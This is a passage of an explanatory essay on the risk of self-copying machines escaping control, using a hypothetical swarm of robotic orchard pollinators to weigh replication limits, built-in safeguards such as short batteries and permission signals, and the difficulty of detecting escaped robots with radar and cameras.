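The floating dust is even more worrying, because it would need only about three and a half hours to go from blocking 1 per cent of sunlight to blocking all of it. Freitas thinks sensitive dust monitors could detect it much sooner. He also thinks such a machine would be very difficult to build, because it would have to consist almost entirely of the four elements it could get from air and water vapour.

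### Errors and enemies

A replicator doesn't need to run out of food to die out. Let R now stand for the average number of working copies that each machine leaves before it wears out or something destroys it. The population grows only if R is above one. Suppose each pollinator attempted three copies in its life and 30 per cent of them worked. R would be 0.9, and ten thousand escaped robots would produce a total of

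10,000 / (1 − 0.9) = 100,000 robots, including the originals

before the last one stopped. If 40 per cent worked, R would be 1.2 and the population would grow 38-fold in 20 generations. A modest improvement in quality therefore separates a nuisance that ends by itself from one that doesn't.

Copying errors could keep R low. If a replicator has a billion atoms and any misplaced atom ruins it, an error rate of one atom in a billion leaves 37 per cent of copies working. At one in a hundred million, only about one copy in 22,000 works. Real machines would tolerate some errors, as cells do. Heat makes errors more likely. Freitas cites a tiny force sensor that gives a false reading 0.2 per cent of the time at room temperature and 3 per cent at 500 kelvin. Errors could in principle also improve a replicator, as in evolution, but only if faulty copies survive often enough for selection to act on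 them.

Predators and countermeasures also lower R. Swallows might eat robotic pollinators, but nothing is known to eat diamond, which many of the machines Drexler and Freitas had in mind would be made of. Freitas proposes clearing the air of replicating dust with robots that carry fine nets and can't copy themselves. A million towns would each release 88 kilograms of these robots, which would sweep the whole atmosphere in a day. This shows that the quantities needn't be enormous, but neither the nets nor the dust exists. Freitas and Merkle report that Bill Joy, a computer scientist who had called for an end to this research, found the proposed defences so dangerous that he couldn't imagine anyone deploying them.

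Freitas recommends an immediate international moratorium on building artificial replicators that forage for themselves, with exceptions for biology and computer simulations. He also recommends using satellites to watch the Earth's surface continuously for unexplained hot spots, and starting a long research programme on defences, including ways to tell friendly machines from hostile ones.

### Does anyone need a replicator that can live in the wild?

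By 2004, Drexler had changed his emphasis. With Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, he published *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, which argues that factories can gain the benefits of copying without using free-living replicators. Tiny tools fixed inside a factory could make the parts for a second factory, and the two could then make two more. Output would still grow exponentially, but no tool could leave the factory, find its own fuel or materials, or work by itself. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) called such systems simpler and more efficient, and complained that talk of runaway machines had distracted people from more serious matters.

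Phoenix's organisation lists five abilities that grey goo would have to combine in one tiny robot. It must travel, protect itself with a shell, carry and read its own blueprint, break down whatever it finds into usable chemicals, and build with them. Freitas and Merkle quote the organisation's conclusion that developing molecular manufacturing carries "absolutely no risk" of creating grey goo by accident. The reasoning is good. An accident can break a barrier or let something out, but it is hard to see how one could give a factory tool the ability to break down whatever it finds into usable chemicals.

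Saying there is "absolutely no risk" is still an overstatement, because somebody could combine the five abilities on purpose and then lose control of the result. The organisation itself mentions blackmail and irresponsible hobbyists, whom it compares to people who release computer viruses. Freitas and Merkle similarly concede that people can still build a machine that is pointless and inefficient. Phoenix and Drexler want to ban anything resembling a dangerous self-copying nanomachine, which is close to Freitas's moratorium.

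Other scientists doubted that there was anything to ban. Many participants at a 2003 workshop thought self-replicating nanorobots were probably physically impossible, according to the Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003). The study's final report, which the Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering published in July 2004, was more cautious. It found no evidence that anyone would develop such machines in the foreseeable future and advised regulators to focus on more immediate problems, such as the health effects of very small particles.

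Researchers disagree mainly about whether machinery can build reliably with single atoms and molecules. The chemist Richard Smalley argued in 2001 that mechanical fingers would be too fat and too sticky to do this. Eric Drexler answered that enzymes already assemble molecules precisely and that his designs didn't need the fingers Smalley described. No experiment has settled the general question.

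Bacteria prove that something microscopic can copy itself, but they are also evidence that self-copying machines would not quickly outcompete life. Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* discusses whether engineers with better materials could make something that beats existing life in the competition for resources. The fastest bacteria take 15 to 20 minutes to divide and need the right temperature, acidity and food. Freitas's worst case requires a machine that copies itself about ten times faster and can eat everything. Billions of years of evolution have produced nothing like it, but that doesn't prove it is impossible, since engineers have built things that evolution never produced, such as radios.

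### How far self-copying has got

The self-copying machines that exist in 2026 are far from copying themselves without help. Each copies only the part of itself that is easier to make, and people supply the rest.

| Machine | What it has copied | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Cornell University's cube robot, 2005 | A tower of four cubes, in about two and a half minutes | Finished cubes at fixed places, and power through the floor |
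| RepRap, a 3D printer, 2008 | Its own plastic parts | Plastic, motors, electronics and assembly by hand |
| Clusters of frog cells, 2021 | More clusters, usually for one or two generations | Loose frog cells in a dish |

Cornell's robot was made of cubes ten centimetres wide, each containing a motor, magnets and a small computer. It bent over, picked up new cubes and stacked them into a second robot, which could do the same. People had made the cubes, so the robot copied only their arrangement. In 2025, researchers at Columbia University showed robots made of magnetic bars. These robots could grow by taking in loose bars and could help another robot assemble. People had made the bars too, with the motors and batteries already inside.

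The frog-cell clusters look more like grey goo but are even more dependent. Researchers in Vermont and Massachusetts took cells from frog embryos and let them form balls of about 3,000 cells, covered in tiny beating hairs. The balls swam about a dish of loose cells and pushed some into heaps, and the larger heaps became new swimming balls. A computer search found a C-shaped cluster that gathered cells better and extended the copying to as many as four generations. Copying stops without fresh loose cells. The clusters can't eat, and they die within a couple of weeks, once they have used up the food stored in their cells.

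Flying robots can barely power their own flight and cannot copy themselves. The microscopic swimmers from Pennsylvania and Michigan are cheap because a chip factory makes them in large numbers. To copy itself, a swimmer would have to do that manufacturing on its own, powered only by the little light that falls on its solar cells.

### Bees and locusts

People have lived with replicators, from bacteria to horses, for thousands of years. Freitas and Merkle find this encouraging and expect people to keep managing replicators successfully, though some of that experience is less comforting.

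In 1956, the geneticist Warwick Kerr brought African honey bees to Brazil to breed a bee better suited to the tropics. He kept the colonies near Rio Claro, behind grids that let worker bees through but were too narrow for queens. In 1957, a visiting beekeeper removed the grids, and 26 colonies left with their queens. Their descendants interbred with local bees and spread hundreds of kilometres a year, reaching Texas in 1990. They defend their nests much more fiercely than European honey bees, and estimates of deaths from their stings run to around a thousand. Nobody could recall them, and beekeepers had to change how they worked. Many in Brazil eventually came to prefer the new bees, which are hardy and produce well in hot climates.

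The number of colonies that escaped mattered very little, because once a few could live and breed in the forest, recovering half of them would only have delayed the spread. The accident was an ordinary mistake, comparable to a missing file at a drone show.

Desert locusts give a better idea of how fast a population can grow. In 2018, two cyclones brought rain to a remote desert in the south of the Arabian Peninsula, and locusts bred there for three generations without anyone controlling them. The United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) estimated that they multiplied about 8,000-fold in nine months, doubling about every three weeks. The upsurge of 2019 to 2021 then reached more than 20 countries, from East Africa to India.

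One swarm in northern Kenya covered about 2,400 square kilometres and may have contained 100 to 200 billion locusts. A locust weighs around two grams, roughly as much as the heavier insect-scale robots, so the swarm would have weighed several hundred thousand tonnes. The grower's kilogram of pollinators would reach that mass after about 28 doublings. In Ethiopia alone, locusts damaged some 200,000 hectares of cropland and destroyed over 350,000 tonnes of cereals. Governments and the FAO treated more than two million hectares, mostly with pesticide, in a campaign that cost over 200 million dollars. The FAO estimated that the campaign saved crops and milk worth about 1.7 billion dollars.

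At one doubling every three weeks, the locusts would have doubled 59 times in less than three and a half years. They came nowhere near this because vegetation dried up, winds carried swarms into places where they couldn't breed, and people killed them. Even replicators with all five abilities on Phoenix's list soon reach limits on their growth, though they can still ruin a region's harvest first.

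A locust finds everything it needs to reproduce in leaves and damp sand, and its cells do the manufacturing. A robot needs materials that plants don't supply and parts that only specialised factories can make. People can therefore stop it from multiplying by withholding a single part, which would be impossible with an insect. In other ways, self-copying machines might be harder to stop. Locusts and bees have predators, parasites and diseases, and pesticides kill them, whereas a metal or diamond replicator might have no natural enemies. However, identical machines would share the same weaknesses, so one countermeasure might work on every copy unless errors or updates had made some copies different.

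### Accident or design

Accidental self-copying could mean two different things. The first is that robots nobody designed to copy themselves start doing so. For anything like the grower's pollinators, the chance of this is close enough to zero to ignore. A software fault can send a robot to the wrong field or keep it flying in the rain, but it can't give the robot a way to make parts such as lithium batteries from the plants around it. Freitas, who takes grey goo seriously, thinks that replicators able to consume the biosphere are "highly unlikely to arise solely by accident".

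In the second case, somebody designs a replicator that can live on what it finds outdoors and then loses control of it. This can't happen in 2026 because no such machine is known to exist, and building one would require several new inventions. If one did exist, though, its escape would be plausible, and a mistake no larger than the one at Rio Claro might be enough to cause it. The order of events in *Prey* is about right, since its engineers give their robots the ability to breed before losing them.

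Biology is likely to produce an artificial organism that copies itself before robotics produces a machine that does, because cells already copy themselves. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life. They feared that predators and immune systems might fail to recognise such bacteria, which would remove some of the limits on ordinary microbes. Nobody has made one, and the group thought it would take at least a decade.

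The decision to watch for is one that changes what robots can use as raw material. A supplier might one day sell the grower a machine that assembles replacement pollinators from cartridges of finished parts. If the machine went wrong, the copying would stop when the cartridges ran out. A pollinator that made its own parts from sap and soil would save the grower the price of the cartridges, but if it escaped, the supply of cartridges would no longer limit the copying.

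## What controls would have to be built in before release?

The obvious control is a stop command that the operator broadcasts to every robot at once. It can work well for a small swarm, but in a very large one some robots will almost certainly fail to obey. Suppose an operator orders N robots to stop, and each fails to obey with probability q, independently of the others. For a million robots and a probability of 1 in 10,000:

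expected number still active = Nq = 1,000,000 × 0.0001 = 100

chance that every robot stops = (1 − q)ᴺ ≈ e^(−Nq) = e^(−100) ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴

| Robots | Chance that one fails to stop | Expected number still active | Chance that all stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 million | 0.01 | 99% |

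Engineers would find it very hard to prove that their robots meet the standard in the last row. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100 million, they would need about 300 million trials without a failure.

Repeating the stop command reaches robots that missed it by chance, but robots with dead receivers will keep running however often the operator sends it. A shared fault, such as a bad update, could also block the command for the whole swarm.

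### Flying only with permission

Designers can reverse the default so that a robot flies only while it keeps receiving permission. If its receiver fails, the robot then stops flying instead of continuing out of control. When permission stops, the grower's pollinators would have to land and cut the power to their wings, unlike the drones proposed by Giacomossi and colleagues, which return to base.

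The main drawback is unnecessary landings. Suppose the grower sends permission to keep flying every second and 60 per cent of the messages arrive, as in the outdoor tests by Phillips and colleagues. If each pollinator lands after missing ten messages in a row, a swarm of ten thousand will make over 2,000 unnecessary landings an hour. Waiting for 20 missed messages cuts this to about one every four hours, but a robot that really has lost its link then flies on for 20 seconds, long enough to travel 140 metres with a wind of 5 metres per second behind it. Messages usually go missing in bursts, so the real trade-off would be worse.

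The robots also have to keep their receivers on in flight, which might use a tenth of their power. The method can still fail if a software fault resets the countdown in every robot, or if the transmitter keeps sending permission after the grower has tried to stop it. A powerful transmitter could keep robots flying well outside the orchard, so a weak one is safer here.

### Limiting power and working life

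A robot that needs power from outside, like the Berkeley robot, stops when that power is cut, without any command, but supplying the power over an orchard would be expensive. At the power per gram that Lu and colleagues reported, a pollinator needs about 40 milliwatts to fly. A solar cell of one square centimetre that converts a tenth of the light would need light four times as strong as full sun to supply this. Lighting a hectare that brightly would take about 40 megawatts.

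Charging trays are a cheaper way to do the same thing. A pollinator without a solar cell can recharge only at a tray, so the furthest it can fly after leaving one is

d = t(v + w)

where t is the flying time on a full charge, v is the robot's airspeed and w is the wind speed. With v at 2 metres per second and w at 5, a four-minute battery allows 1,680 metres and a one-minute battery 420. This limit holds even if the software fails completely, because no program can put more energy into the battery. The grower pays for it with shorter flights and more trays. It also has a loophole, since a lost robot could recharge at a neighbour's trays if the neighbour had bought the same model. Each tray would have to recognise its own robots and refuse the rest.

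Designers can add a timer that disables a grounded robot so that it doesn't lie dormant for months. A software timer is the lightest kind, but it may restart from zero whenever the robot loses power. A physical timer, such as a part that corrodes or a resistor that slowly drains the battery, is harder to reset.

The robots' working life also has to be predictable, because the last robot to stop matters more than the average one. If robots failed at random and lasted ten days on average, the last of ten thousand would typically run for about 98 days. If they wore out after ten days on average, with a standard deviation of two days, the last would stop around day 18. The grower would have to keep buying replacements in either case.

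The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation that Drexler co-founded, began drafting guidelines in 1999 that apply similar ideas to replicators. Under the guidelines, a replicator must not be able to copy itself in a natural environment. They suggest making it depend on broadcast signals or on an artificial fuel or "vitamin" that doesn't exist outdoors, or giving it a built-in end date. They also recommend encrypting its blueprint so that any copying error scrambles the whole blueprint.

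The artificial vitamin seems the strongest of these controls. An end date that works in all but one of a million replicators is nearly useless, because the survivor could become a million again in 20 doublings. Copying errors might disable a timer, but they are much less likely to let a machine make an ingredient it was designed to lack. Some evidence comes from bacteria that researchers altered to need an artificial amino acid. In 2015, they reported no survivors without it among several hundred billion cells. Nobody has tested the idea on a machine.

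### Fences, nets and wires

Isolation is one of the oldest safeguards in robotics. Factories put fast-moving robot arms behind barriers, or behind light beams that stop the machine when someone crosses them, as Electronic Design's *Are Safe Robot Swarms Possible?* (2012) describes.

A geofence is a boundary set in software, and it suits insect-scale robots badly. It works only if the robot can determine its position, and a satellite receiver with its antenna would probably weigh more than an entire robotic pollinator. If the wind is faster than the robot can fly, a geofence can switch the robot off but can't keep it inside the boundary. The grower could instead mark the edge of the orchard with coded infrared lamps and have each pollinator land when it detects one. A light sensor weighs very little, but a robot flying above the beams would miss them, and bright sunshine might prevent the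 sensor from detecting them.

A net contains the robots without relying on anything built into them. Many fruit growers already hang nets against hail, and a finer mesh would hold robotic pollinators in. It would also keep bees out, so the robots would have to do all the pollinating. Nets can tear, and a worker who left a flap open could let the robots escape, as African bees did at Rio Claro. A greenhouse is a better place for a first release because it is easier to close and shelters the robots from the wind.

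A tether like the MIT robot's power wire is the surest way to contain a robot. But tethers are useful mainly for testing, because ten thousand wires in an orchard would tangle within minutes.

### A cut-off with its own circuit

Permission timers and geofences are only as reliable as the computer that runs them, so Giacomossi and colleagues added their hardware monitor. They designed it for drones searching for people over thinly populated country, and started from the hazards listed below. The last column shows how many events the targets would allow in a million robot-hours if they applied to each robot separately. Ten thousand pollinators would accumulate a million robot-hours in 100 hours of flying.

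| Hazard | Severity | Target per flight hour | Events allowed in a million robot-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several drones collide with each other or the ground | Catastrophic | Below 10⁻⁹ | 0.001 |
| Someone takes control of the swarm without permission | Catastrophic | Below 10⁻⁹ | 0.001 |
| One drone crashes out of control | Hazardous | Below 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 |
| Command link lost | Major | Below 10⁻⁵ | 10 |
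| Search target missed | Minor | Below 10⁻³ | 1,000 |

Even over empty country, they rate an uncontrolled crash as hazardous, because a drone that is out of control could leave its geofence and enter airspace used by other aircraft. The rate of such crashes is roughly

λ_crash = λ_computer × (1 − C) + λ_monitor

where λ_computer is the failure rate of the flight computer, C is the share of its failures that the monitor catches, and λ_monitor is the rate of undetected faults in the monitor itself. Giacomossi and colleagues assume 10⁻⁴ per hour for the computer and 10⁻⁸ for the monitor. To keep the crash rate below 10⁻⁷, C must then exceed 0.9991. If the computer failed only a tenth as often, 0.991 would be enough.

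The monitor and the computer might share a power supply or a clock. If 1 per cent of computer failures also disabled the monitor, C could be at most 0.99, and the crash rate would be about 10⁻⁶, ten times the target.

The design is meant for drones of more than ten kilograms, a hundred thousand times the weight of a pollinator, and Giacomossi and colleagues say that very small drones can't carry the duplicate hardware. The seven-milligram microcontroller on the MIT robot would alone be 7 per cent of a pollinator's weight. The return procedure doesn't scale down either. Each drone flies home at its own altitude to prevent collisions when the whole swarm returns at once. If ten thousand pollinators each needed a lane ten centimetres deep, the lanes would reach a kilometre high.

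An insect-scale robot could carry a much simpler cut-off, such as a small timing circuit that cuts power to the wings unless the main computer keeps resetting it with fresh permission. This would stop the wings if the computer froze. To also stop them when the computer keeps resetting the timer by mistake, the circuit would have to check the permission itself.

### Parts that disappear

Soldiers leave so many cheap radios and sensors on the battlefield that recovering every one is almost impossible, according to *This Web Feature Will Disappear in 5 Seconds* (2013) by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. DARPA responded by funding electronics that could physically vanish. It wanted devices whose lifetime could be programmed, adjusted during use or ended by a trigger, according to its *Vanishing Programmable Resources*.

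IBM won a $3.5 million contract to build chips on strained glass that would shatter into powder. Vision Systems Design's *This blog will self-destruct* reports that an outside radio signal was meant to trigger the shattering. A radio trigger makes sense for keeping a chip out of enemy hands, but for a lost robot it has the same weakness as a stop command, because the chip stays whole if the receiver is dead.

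DARPA (2015) then announced ICARUS, a programme of about $8 million over 26 months to make whole aircraft disappear after delivering supplies. Researchers had already made small plastic panels that turned straight from solid to gas. According to the requirement quoted by IBTimes UK, after a night drop the aircraft had to vanish within four hours of delivery or 30 minutes after morning twilight, whichever came first. Smithsonian magazine's *These Mushroom-Based Drones Eat Themselves at Mission's End* describes a proposed design that used a cardboard-like material grown from fungus.

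The engineering company MORSE got furthest, with a gliding aircraft made of a thin film that breaks down into a clear liquid in heat or sunlight. Slice of MIT's *Using Daylight to Make Drones Disappear* describes successful tests of the aircraft's flight and of the material, but these were separate tests. The guidance system, slightly smaller than a tennis ball, would have stayed behind. In a lost robot, the electronics left behind would include the battery a child might swallow.

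Sunlight is a useful trigger because it doesn't depend on a radio or a program. But pollinators work by day, so their wings would have to survive a few days of sun and then fail. Damp has a similar problem, because a dewy morning could ruin the whole swarm. Even a material that broke down in four hours would act far too slowly to stop a four-minute escape. Degradable materials are mainly useful for keeping lost robots from flying again or piling up as litter.

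### The landmine standard

A weapons treaty offers the best existing model for devices that nobody will collect. *Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, sets two limits for anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or by artillery:

- No more than 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days.
- No more than one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days.

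The treaty came into force in December 1998 and has 106 parties, according to the UN Treaty Collection's *Protocol II, as amended on 3 May 1996*.

To meet the second limit, each mine needs a backup that makes it useless, usually a battery that runs flat. If one mine in ten fails to destroy itself, the backup can fail in at most one in a hundred of those, since 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. For 10,000 devices, this standard would allow up to 1,000 to remain intact after a month and up to 10 to still work after four months. For a million devices, up to 1,000 could still work after four months.

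These requirements cover how manufacturers design and build the mines, which can perform much worse in the field. After the 2006 war in Lebanon, a study by Norwegian People's Aid and others estimated that about 10 per cent of one type of self-destructing cluster bomblet had failed to explode, although tests had suggested around 1 per cent.

Three parts of the standard would need changing for robots. The first is the deadline, which was designed for mines that stay where they land. The solar-powered robot imagined earlier, drifting 2.4 kilometres a day, could be 72 kilometres away after 30 days and 288 kilometres away after 120. A regulator would do better to choose an acceptable distance and calculate the deadline from it.

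The treaty's definition of self-deactivation is more useful as it stands. It requires the irreversible exhaustion of an essential part, such as a battery. A flat battery that sunlight can recharge would not count, and it shouldn't count for a lost robot, because the robot could start up again.

The treaty's detectability rule is harder to apply to very small robots. It requires anti-personnel mines to give a metal detector at least as strong a signal as eight grams of iron, and eight grams is 80 times the weight of a robotic pollinator.

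The treaty also lets armies use hand-laid mines without these timers inside a marked, guarded fence, as long as they clear the mines before leaving. But it suspends those duties if enemy action forces an army out of the area. A fence protects people only while someone guards it. Timers keep working after the owner has gone, which is a good reason to require them for robots even inside a net.

### Ten questions and a life cycle

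To choose among these safeguards, somebody has to ask early enough what could go wrong. *A checklist for safe robot swarms* (Hunt and Hauert, 2020) proposes ten questions that engineers should answer before a swarm leaves the laboratory. The second column applies these questions to the orchard.

| Question | The grower's pollinators |
|---|---|
| Is this an ethical use of a swarm? | Probably, if it doesn't harm bees |
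| Does it comply with the law? | Aviation and environmental rules may both apply |
| Can anyone analyse its failures? | Trays can log returns, but lost robots hold few records |
| Can users prevent unwanted behaviour? | Only through a few orders to the whole group |
| Can one robot cause physical harm? | Yes, for example to an eye |
| Can the swarm's emergent behaviour cause physical harm? | Yes, if too many robots visit the same blossom |
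| Can one robot behave unsafely? | Yes, if it keeps flying after losing its link |
| Can a failure of the swarm's behaviour be unsafe? | Yes, if the group follows flowers over the fence |
| Can someone hack one robot? | Less easily if it accepts very few commands |
| Can someone subvert the swarm? | Yes, perhaps with a false lamp or permission signal |

Hunt and Hauert apply the questions to a hypothetical group of 100 floating robots that monitor pollution in an enclosed harbour. In their plan, a broadcast message stops the robots, which then gather in one place for collection, and any robot that breaks down switches itself off. The plan is reasonable at this scale and in a closed harbour, but would be poor for a million robots in the open air. If each robot had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing to stop, there would be a 99 per cent chance that all 100 stopped. The plan also assumes that a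 broken robot can detect its own fault.

Winfield and colleagues build these questions into a process that covers a swarm's whole life. Before anyone designs a robot, a group that includes local residents, regulators and environmental organisations considers the idea and can reject it. Engineers and members of that group then assess the risks of the written requirements. Simulations, trials with real robots and formal checks follow the design stage, and then there is a second risk review. Once the swarm is in use, the operator records what the robots do, and reuses or recycles them when their work ends.

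A governance board oversees the working swarm and can order changes. It watches most closely during a probation period. The board ends probation only when unexpected behaviour has become rare enough, and probation starts again after a serious accident.

They also assess four imagined swarms for risks ranging from collisions to job losses. The ratings are their own estimates of likelihood, and the risks closest to loss of control are these:

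| Imagined swarm | Risk | Rating | Proposed control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery robots in a city | Collisions or blocked routes | Medium | Visible robots that avoid gathering |
| 30 firefighting aircraft over California | Collisions, crashes or misplaced drops | Medium | Circling as a fallback, and flight recorders |
| The same aircraft | Putting out a fire that someone lit on purpose | High | Human approval |
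| Hundreds of floating pollution sensors | Robots becoming pollution themselves | Medium | Biodegradable robots that are easy to collect |
| Microscopic robots that treat cancer | No control after injection | Medium | A "stop and clear" signal |

The last row is the least convincing. Winfield and colleagues imagine trillions of robots in one body. If one in 10,000 ignored a shutdown signal, 100 million would stay active for every trillion injected, and nobody has yet shown how to build such a signal. Robots under decentralised control can also still share a program, a power source and the weather, so Winfield and colleagues are too optimistic when they say that such a swarm has no common-mode failure point.

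### Releasing a few at a time

Releasing the swarm in stages limits how many robots a mistake can affect. The grower might start with 100 pollinators, count them back into their trays at dusk, and release more only if all have returned. If n robots go out and none is missing, the grower can be 95 per cent confident that the loss rate is below about 3/n. If all 100 return, the loss rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, which would mean losing 300 robots from the full swarm of 10,000. A trial of 1,000 with no losses would reduce that figure to 30.

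Larger groups can also behave in new ways, as the e-pucks did once there were five of them. Doubling the swarm at each stage is therefore safer than multiplying it by ten, but it takes longer, which matters because fruit trees blossom for only a few weeks. A string of calm days could make the robots look safer than they are. Abeywickrama and Wilson (2023) describe a process called AERoS for gathering evidence about emergent behaviour before deployment, which could help decide what evidence to require at each stage.

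The robots might do some of the checking themselves. In *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*, Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) simulated robots that estimate how much of a floor is white and vote out members whose reports look wrong. The swarm expels any robot that appears on at least half of the lists of suspects. Newcomers can't vote until they have contributed enough believable estimates.

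The swarm expelled fewer healthy robots when it required ten such estimates instead of one. But in one experiment, deceptive robots whose reports stayed close to the average still made up about a third of the swarm. A vote like this could keep a faulty pollinator from misleading the others, but it would not bring the robot down. If the pollinator kept flying after being expelled, it might be harder to track.

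### Which combination would contain the pollinators?

The most useful safeguards for the orchard are also among the simplest. Each pollinator could have no solar cell and a battery that lasts for one minute of flight. At the power and battery performance reported by Lu and colleagues, the battery would weigh about 11 milligrams. About a dozen trays per hectare would put every blossom within 20 metres of one, a ten-second flight each way. A resistor across the battery would drain it in about six hours, using less than half a per cent of the power needed for flight.

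| Safeguard | Limit in a 5 m/s wind | Does it work if all the robots' software fails? |
|---|---|---|
| One-minute battery that charges only in its own trays | 420 metres of flight | Yes |
| Drain resistor | About six hours of battery power | Yes |
| Permission renewed every second | 140 metres after losing the signal | Only with a separate cut-off circuit |
| Net over the orchard | The orchard, unless someone leaves a gap | Yes |
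| Release in stages | The number released so far | Yes |

If a bad update makes all ten thousand pollinators fly off at noon while the net is open, they come down within about 420 metres, or slightly further if they fall from a height. They could reach an area of about six hectares, compared with a square kilometre for the four-minute battery, and nearly all of them have no power left by evening. If one resistor in a thousand has a broken connection, ten robots stay charged for longer, but none has more than a minute of flight left in total. A wind of 15 metres per second would extend the limit to about a kilometre, so the grower should still keep the swarm in its trays on stormy days.

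The battery, the trays and the resistor together set this limit. Adding a solar cell would let the robots take off again the next morning, and removing the resistor would let them lie dormant and fly on another day. The permission signal and the net would make most escapes much shorter, but the worst case doesn't depend on them. A stop command and a geofence would be useful in ordinary operation but would change the limit very little.

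The six hectares would still be littered with robots, about one for every six square metres, and a child could find one. The swarm would also be less useful than a hive of bees, which can forage several kilometres from home.

These restrictions are practical in an orchard because the flowers are all in one place. Robots that monitor a forest all summer can't return to a tray every minute, and they may need sunlight to keep working. Their designers would have to rely on a fixed working life and on materials that break down, and nobody seems to have demonstrated either in a free-flying robot lighter than a gram.

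## Could escaped robots be found and stopped?

If the built-in controls fail, people have to search for the robots. Engineers designed today's drone detectors for machines thousands of times heavier than the grower's robotic pollinators, and biologists designed insect radars to detect insects flying far above an orchard.

### Radar, cameras, microphones and radio receivers

A radar sends out radio waves and measures the echo. *Micro-UAV Detection with a Low-Grazing Angle Millimeter Wave Radar* (2019) gives the standard formula for its maximum range:

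R = ⁴√( PₜG²λ²σ / (Pᵣ(4π)³L) )

where:

- Pₜ is the transmitted power, and Pᵣ the weakest echo the receiver can detect
- G is the antenna gain, which measures how tightly the antenna focuses the beam
- λ is the wavelength, and L the losses along the way
- σ is the target's radar cross-section, an area that expresses how strongly it reflects.

A radar's detection range varies with the fourth root of the target's radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly it reflects, so a target that reflects a ten-thousandth as strongly can be detected at a tenth of the distance. *Introduction to Drone Detection Radar with Emphasis on Automatic Target Recognition* (Gong, Yan and colleagues, 2023) gives a cross-section of about 0.01 square metres for a Phantom camera drone. *Combining radio-telemetry and radar measurements to test optimal foraging* reports that one insect radar can detect cross-sections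 as small as 3 square millimetres. A radar that detects a Phantom at 5 kilometres would therefore detect an insect with that cross-section at about 660 metres, if nothing else were in the way.

The range at which radar can detect a robot falls as the robot gets smaller, and it falls faster once the robot is much smaller than the radar's wavelength, which is often about three centimetres. Halving the length of a robot that small cuts its echo to 1/64 and the detection range to about a third.

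For radar, clutter is usually a bigger problem than distance. Gong and colleagues explain that air defence radars filter out small, slow, low targets so that clouds and birds don't cause false alarms. A drone radar has to keep those targets and then separate drones from birds, people and vehicles. A robotic pollinator flying between apple trees would be hidden among moving leaves.

Cameras lose a small target when it takes up only a few pixels, as *EventRadar* (2026) notes of distant drones. *Drone Detection and Tracking in Real-Time by Fusion of Different Sensing Modalities* (2022) reports tests on three drones between 10 and 40 centimetres across. The software found 88 per cent of the drones that were at least 15 pixels wide in the thermal camera's images, but only 48 per cent of those narrower than five pixels. That camera spreads a 24-degree view over 320 pixels, so a 30-centimetre drone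 is five pixels wide at 46 metres, while a one-centimetre robot is five pixels wide at 1.5 metres. A lens with ten times the magnification would increase the distance for the robot to 15 metres, but would cover only a hundredth as much of the sky.

Microphones can detect drones by the sound of their rotors. *Acoustic Drone Package Delivery Detection* (2026) cites tests in which detection accuracy fell to 70 per cent at 100 metres and was much worse in wind noise above 54 decibels. A robot that emits a ten-thousandth of the sound power can be heard at about a hundredth of the distance. Even the Black Hornet, a military helicopter of about 33 grams, is small and quiet enough to be hard to detect at close range, according to the *DECISIVE Benchmarking Data Report* (2023).

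Radio receivers can detect the signals between a drone and its pilot, but *EchoHawk* (2026) points out that this method fails against autonomous machines that transmit very little. A robotic pollinator with a dead transmitter emits no radio signal to detect, and once it lands, it is also silent and motionless.

The table shows how much range depends on the equipment and the target. Gong and colleagues collected the first row from manufacturers' websites, and the next three rows come from the tests on three drones. The beetle figure comes from *Migratory flight behaviour of the pollen beetle Meligethes aeneus*, and the figure for larger insects comes from *Mass seasonal bioflows of high-flying insect migrants* (Hu, Lim and colleagues, 2016).

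| Sensor | Target | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Drone radar | Phantom-sized drone | 2–10 km, as claimed |
| Cameras | Drones of 10–40 cm | Tested up to 200 m |
| Microphone | The same drones | 35–45 m |
| Small radar module | The same drones | 18–24 m |
| Upward-pointing insect radar | Insects above 10 mg | 150–1,200 m |
| Upward-pointing insect radar | Beetles of 1–2 mg | 150–195 m |

Radar can detect a flying object as small as a pollinator at a useful distance if the object flies through a narrow beam high above the ground.

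### Telling a robot from an insect

Hu and colleagues combined ten years of radar records with catches from nets hung under balloons. They estimated that 3.37 trillion insects a year, weighing 3,200 tonnes, migrate more than 150 metres above a 70,000-square-kilometre area of southern England. That averages about 130,000 per square kilometre per day.

Sorting by weight removes nearly all the insects. More than 99 per cent weighed under 10 milligrams, and only about 1.5 billion a year weighed between 70 and 500 milligrams, the same range as the robot pollinators. That is about 60 insects per square kilometre per day, so ten thousand robots at that height would stand out clearly.

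The robotic pollinators would be hard to find with radar because they fly near the ground. Bauer, Tielens and Haest (2024) explain in *Monitoring aerial insect biodiversity* that upward-pointing radars typically can't record anything in the first tens of metres. In that layer, the bees from a single hive would outnumber the robots, and each bee weighs about as much as a robot. Weather radars cover much more sky, but measure everything in a large block of air together. Bauer and colleagues describe one that recorded about 45 million grasshoppers around Las Vegas, weighing 30 tonnes in total, whereas the grower's swarm weighs one kilogram.

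Drones, birds and insects can return similar radar echoes and follow similar paths, according to *An Overview of Cellular ISAC for Low-Altitude UAV* (2024), so even a good echo doesn't identify its source. Spinning rotors, however, add a distinctive flicker to the signal (a micro-Doppler signature). *Micro-Doppler-Coded Drone Identification* (2024) shows that a radar can detect a drone's movement at distances where the echo is too weak to show this flicker. Doubling the range at which the flicker is visible requires sixteen times the power.

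The method would probably work less well on robots with flapping wings, because they flap a few hundred times a second, as bees and mosquitoes do. Thousands of robots from one factory might all flap at nearly the same rate, unlike real bees. That could help distinguish the robots from insects, but nobody seems to have tested it.

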